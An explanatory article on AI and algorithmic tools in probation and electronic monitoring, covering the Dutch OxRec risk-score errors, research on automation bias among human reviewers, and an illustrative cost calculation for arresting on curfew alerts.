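| Detecting unusual movement | Software that learns each wearer's routine | Simulation by researchers in South Korea |

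Justice Transcribe summarised more than 1.5 million meetings in its first eleven months. If, hypothetically, one summary in a hundred contained a serious mistake, the tool would have put more than 15,000 serious mistakes into case files. An officer who later decides whether a late return is part of a pattern will read the summary without having heard the conversation.

Officers can correct AI summaries, but that takes some of the time the tool is supposed to save. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues note that AI reportedly halved note-taking time, but warn that checking its output can add work or move it to someone else. When Hertfordshire police tried AI-written witness statements, officers saved time, but disclosure staff and prosecutors had to disclose every version the tool had produced.

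The crime-mapping tool has more direct consequences for wearers. It compares their GPS positions with the locations of recorded crimes, and staff review the matches before preparing evidence packs for police. A match can make someone a suspect even if they have followed all their supervision rules. GPS drift could therefore falsely link a wearer to a crime, even far from any curfew zone.

The idea of ranking alerts is old. In 2016 Heaton warned that GPS data could overwhelm officers without analytical tools, and described a prototype called TRACKS that raised automated alerts about people's movements. Analytics did not seem to influence agencies' choice of vendor much. The National Institute of Justice promotes AI as a potential "force multiplier" that could help officers decide who needs attention first. Vendors' accounts need careful reading. For example, Tyler Technologies' *Inside Placer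 County's Decision to Shape AI-Driven Probation* praises a Californian county that won the company's own 2026 award, but acknowledges that the AI work is "still unfolding".

The Home Office already has review software that suggests whether a migrant should stay on an ankle tag.

Breach predictions would be harder for wearers to contest than alerts, because nobody can prove that they were not going to break curfew next week. With an alert, the wearer can sometimes prove that they were at home. The compliance records used to train a prediction model may also contain false alerts. The model could rate a man as high-risk because he sleeps in a basement with poor reception, and an officer who reviewed his file would find the same alerts, which would appear to confirm the prediction.

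### Seven years of wrong scores in the Netherlands

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people, including on conditions such as a ban on entering an area. Since 2018 they have used OxRec in part of that work. This algorithm uses 13 factors, including drug use and income, to estimate a person's chance of reoffending within two years. The officer compares the score with their own assessment and can depart from the score if they give reasons.

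The Dutch justice inspectorate concluded in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"; Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) that the OxRec software had not made a correct prediction since its introduction. The software swapped the formulas for people in custody and people not in custody. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made the predicted risk too low. A third mistake put people who had spent less than six months in custody in the wrong group, but the swapped formulas cancelled it out.

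The model also had problems. Its developers built it using data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and the Dutch service defined 11 of the 13 factors differently. Its score for telling reoffenders from others was 0.68 in a Dutch test, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To estimate the effect of all these faults, the inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers through the software with and without the faults. The risk category for general reoffending was wrong in about 21% of combinations (too low in 14.4% and too high in 6.7%). For violent reoffending, it was wrong in about 6%. Officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, so if the same 21% error rate applied to real cases, it would mean roughly 9,000 wrong categories for general reoffending a year. This is a rough estimate because real people are not spread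 evenly across the possible combinations of answers.

Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, had also warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score in OxRec could act as a stand-in for ethnicity. The probation service judged that it was not discriminating but did not measure whether it was. The inspectorate found that both the neighbourhood score and income probably act as stand-ins for race or nationality.

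People made the final assessments throughout this period. Their conclusions matched OxRec's in 78% of cases, which could mean that they deferred to it or reached the same view from the same facts. In its training materials, the service told officers that the tool did not replace their judgement. But officers also heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was about as reliable as a coin toss, and the software showed them the score immediately before asking for their conclusion. Some of the five officers the inspectorate interviewed said the score could settle a doubtful case.

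The other 22% is perhaps more worrying, because officers disagreed with OxRec thousands of times a year and still nobody discovered the swapped formulas. An officer who thinks one score looks too high will change that assessment and move on. The inspectorate found the fault by examining the program code and design documents, which was not part of any officer's job.

The inspectorate told the service's directors about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Colleagues would check one another's assessments during the pause. The service intends to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements.

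A member of parliament asked why the pause had taken so long and how many violent offenders the errors had put back on the street. The junior justice minister replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) that the service had needed time to prepare new working arrangements. The advice rested on human judgement, which may have prevented some of the harm. But nobody could reconstruct that judgement, so the government could not establish whether the errors had changed any advice or sentence. If the software had stored each officer's own conclusion before showing the score, researchers could now compare the two.

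### How often do reviewers correct the machine?

Unlike the Dutch records, experiments can show whether a reviewer's decision was correct, because the researchers know the right answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved them across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. It corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

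Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 assessments, but that total includes all those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, experts must therefore have given in more than 7% of the time. Time pressure did not change how often they gave in, though it seemed to make their errors larger. After filtering, too few data remained for formal statistical tests, so the finding about time pressure is tentative.

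Training may reduce some errors by reviewers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. It defined automation bias as following incorrect advice, and found a rate of 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. But the cadets were no more likely than the public to follow correct advice. For an alert reviewer, that would mean fewer wrongful arrests but no improvement in acting on real breaches. The experiment did not test the other kind of automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer who sees only alerts cannot catch a breach that the monitor missed.

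Explaining an AI system's output to reviewers, a popular remedy for automation bias, doesn't reliably prevent it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker effects or none. This is encouraging for probation, where officers know the job and often the person. But the survey attributes much of the bias to people having no reason to check properly, and an officer whose last fifty alerts were all false may also see little reason to check.

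In courts, human reviewers do not always improve accuracy. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted defendants' behaviour with or without a risk score. Those with the score did better than those without it, but significantly worse than the score alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead reports that the score did not improve accuracy in the same experiment. Both report that the score affected Black and white defendants differently.

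*Man and machine* also cites a study in which judges followed a pretrial tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Like the Dutch 78%, this figure does not show whether review worked, because the judges could have overruled the tool when it was right. Another study cited in the paper found that some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse. An agency therefore needs to know how often its reviewers are right when they disagree with the software, which it could measure by adding alerts whose correct answers are already known to the queue.

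### Can a human-review rule make things worse?

Ben Green, who co-authored the 2019 experiment, argues that people are generally poor at spotting an algorithm's errors, so a rule that relies on them to do so legitimises flawed tools. In his view, the agency can defend an unreliable system by pointing to the official who approves each output, and if something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the managers who bought the system. Green would require agencies to show, before they use a tool, that it suits the purpose and that their reviewers can catch its mistakes.

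OxRec fits this argument well. In its policy, the probation service described the score as an aid to professional judgement, and it repeated this after the inspectorate had found the errors. The policy was accurate about who made the decision, but it did nothing to get the formulas checked.

The best evidence on this question comes from a field trial in child protection, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). The researchers randomly gave some workers an algorithm's support when deciding which cases to investigate. In a sample of 4,681, admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Workers directed more investigations to children at greater risk, but did not follow the algorithm mechanically. The researchers estimate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

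The trial is stronger evidence than a laboratory task because the workers were making real decisions and it measured harm to children. The result does not necessarily apply to ankle monitors, because a child-protection investigation gathers more information, whereas an arrest already takes away someone's liberty. The trial also doesn't really contradict Green, since the tool passed the kind of test he wants agencies to run first.

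*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out conditions for useful oversight. Reviewers should know that they may overrule the tool and should practise on cases where it was wrong. They also need to see the tool's limits when they decide, and must not be penalised at work for slowing things down. The EU's AI Act will require some of these conditions for high-risk systems, but they matter just as much for a simple curfew alert.

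### How likely must a breach be before an arrest?

Even a perfect reviewer needs a rule for uncertain alerts. The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a wrongful arrest does 1 unit of harm, missing a real breach does 4 units, and the probability that the alert is true is *p*.

- Expected harm of leaving the wearer alone: 4 × *p*.
- Expected harm of making the arrest: 1 × (1 − *p*).

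Arrest does less harm when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 20%. In the earlier base-rate example, 17% of alerts (30 of 179) were true, so an alert alone would not justify an arrest.

Now suppose staff phone each wearer first, and this check keeps 95% of the true alerts and clears 90% of the false ones.

- True alerts left: 30 × 0.95 = 28.5.
- False alerts left: 149 × 0.10 = 14.9.
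- Chance that a remaining alert is true: 28.5 ÷ 43.4 = 66%.

An arrest is now well above the threshold. In the same units, the daily harm would be 149 from arresting everyone, 120 from arresting nobody, and about 21 from checking first. Of that 21, 14.9 comes from wrongful arrests and 6 from the 1.5 breaches that the check misses.

The answer depends heavily on the harm ratio.

| Harm of a missed breach compared with a wrongful arrest | Arrest if the alert is more likely true than | Alert alone (17%) | After the phone check (66%) |
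|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 67% | No | No |
| The same | 50% | No | Yes |
| 4 times | 20% | No | Yes |
| 5 times | 16.7% | Yes, barely | Yes |
| 20 times | 4.8% | Yes | Yes |

Raising the ratio from four to five reverses the answer for an unchecked alert, although the evidence is the same. Better data cannot settle which ratio is right, because choosing one means weighing a victim's safety against a wearer's liberty. If a wearer's battery goes flat at home, a night in jail may well be the greater harm. If a man is approaching the house of someone he has threatened, a ratio of 20 could be too low. Software that recommends arrests has to contain such a ratio, perhaps only as a cut-off score that an engineer chose. The agency should openly set different ratios for different kinds of alert.

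Phoning people before arresting them spares about 134 of them a wrongful arrest and misses 1.5 breaches, so it does less harm than arresting everyone unless a missed breach is more than about 89 times as bad as a wrongful arrest. This calculation leaves out delay, which could be the most important factor near a victim's home. In those cases, police could set off while staff make the call.

The rule also favors arrest by assuming that an arrest prevents all the harm of a real breach and that jailing someone who did break a minor rule does no harm.

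The benefit disappears quickly if review becomes a formality. If busy staff phone only half of the wearers and approve arrests for the rest, wrongful arrests rise from about 15 to 82 a day. Only 26% of the people arrested would have broken a rule.

### Matching safeguards to failures

Agencies and courts have several other safeguards available, and each is good at catching different mistakes.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
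|---|---|---|
| Contacting the wearer before an arrest | Lost signals, drift and flat batteries | Errors about events weeks earlier, or a wearer whose phone is dead |
| A judge's decision before jail | Thin evidence and good excuses | A wrong reading that looks convincing |
| Recording the cause of each alert | Homes or devices that keep producing false alerts | The first few errors, before a pattern appears |
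| Giving the wearer the underlying data | Weak signals or impossible movements in one person's record | Errors affecting people who have no one to interpret the data |
| Independent testing | Faults across a whole programme, including missed breaches | A mistyped curfew or a permission nobody recorded |

For an ordinary curfew alert, the first step should be to contact the person under supervision, because this is quick and brings in new evidence, especially over video, as in Massachusetts. Contact would not have caught OxRec's errors, because a person could have answered every question truthfully without knowing that the software was using the wrong formula.

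Judges were not well placed to notice either. The inspectorate found references to OxRec in 97 published rulings, but a judge who read "medium risk" in an advice report would have had no reason to doubt the arithmetic. Researchers had published the formula and each report gave the percentage score, so an expert with the person's answers could have recalculated it, though few defendants could pay for that. A tester with a handful of worked examples could have found the swap before the first real case, and the inspectorate now recommends verifying the software after every change.

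A judge remains the best protection when everyone knows the evidence is weak. When a monitor is broken, even the legal ground for custody may be uncertain. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *inspectieonderzoek Vrijheid aan banden* (2026) is a note to the junior minister about a separate inspection of electronic monitoring. It attaches a request for advice on the basis for detaining someone when the monitoring malfunctions. Using software to rank alerts more accurately cannot settle that question.

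Recording what caused each alert does the least to help someone facing immediate arrest, but an agency needs those records before it lets AI rank its alerts. A model has to learn from past alerts whose outcomes are known. If staff guessed when they closed those alerts, the model will learn to reproduce their guesses, and the reviewers who made them will probably find its rankings sensible.
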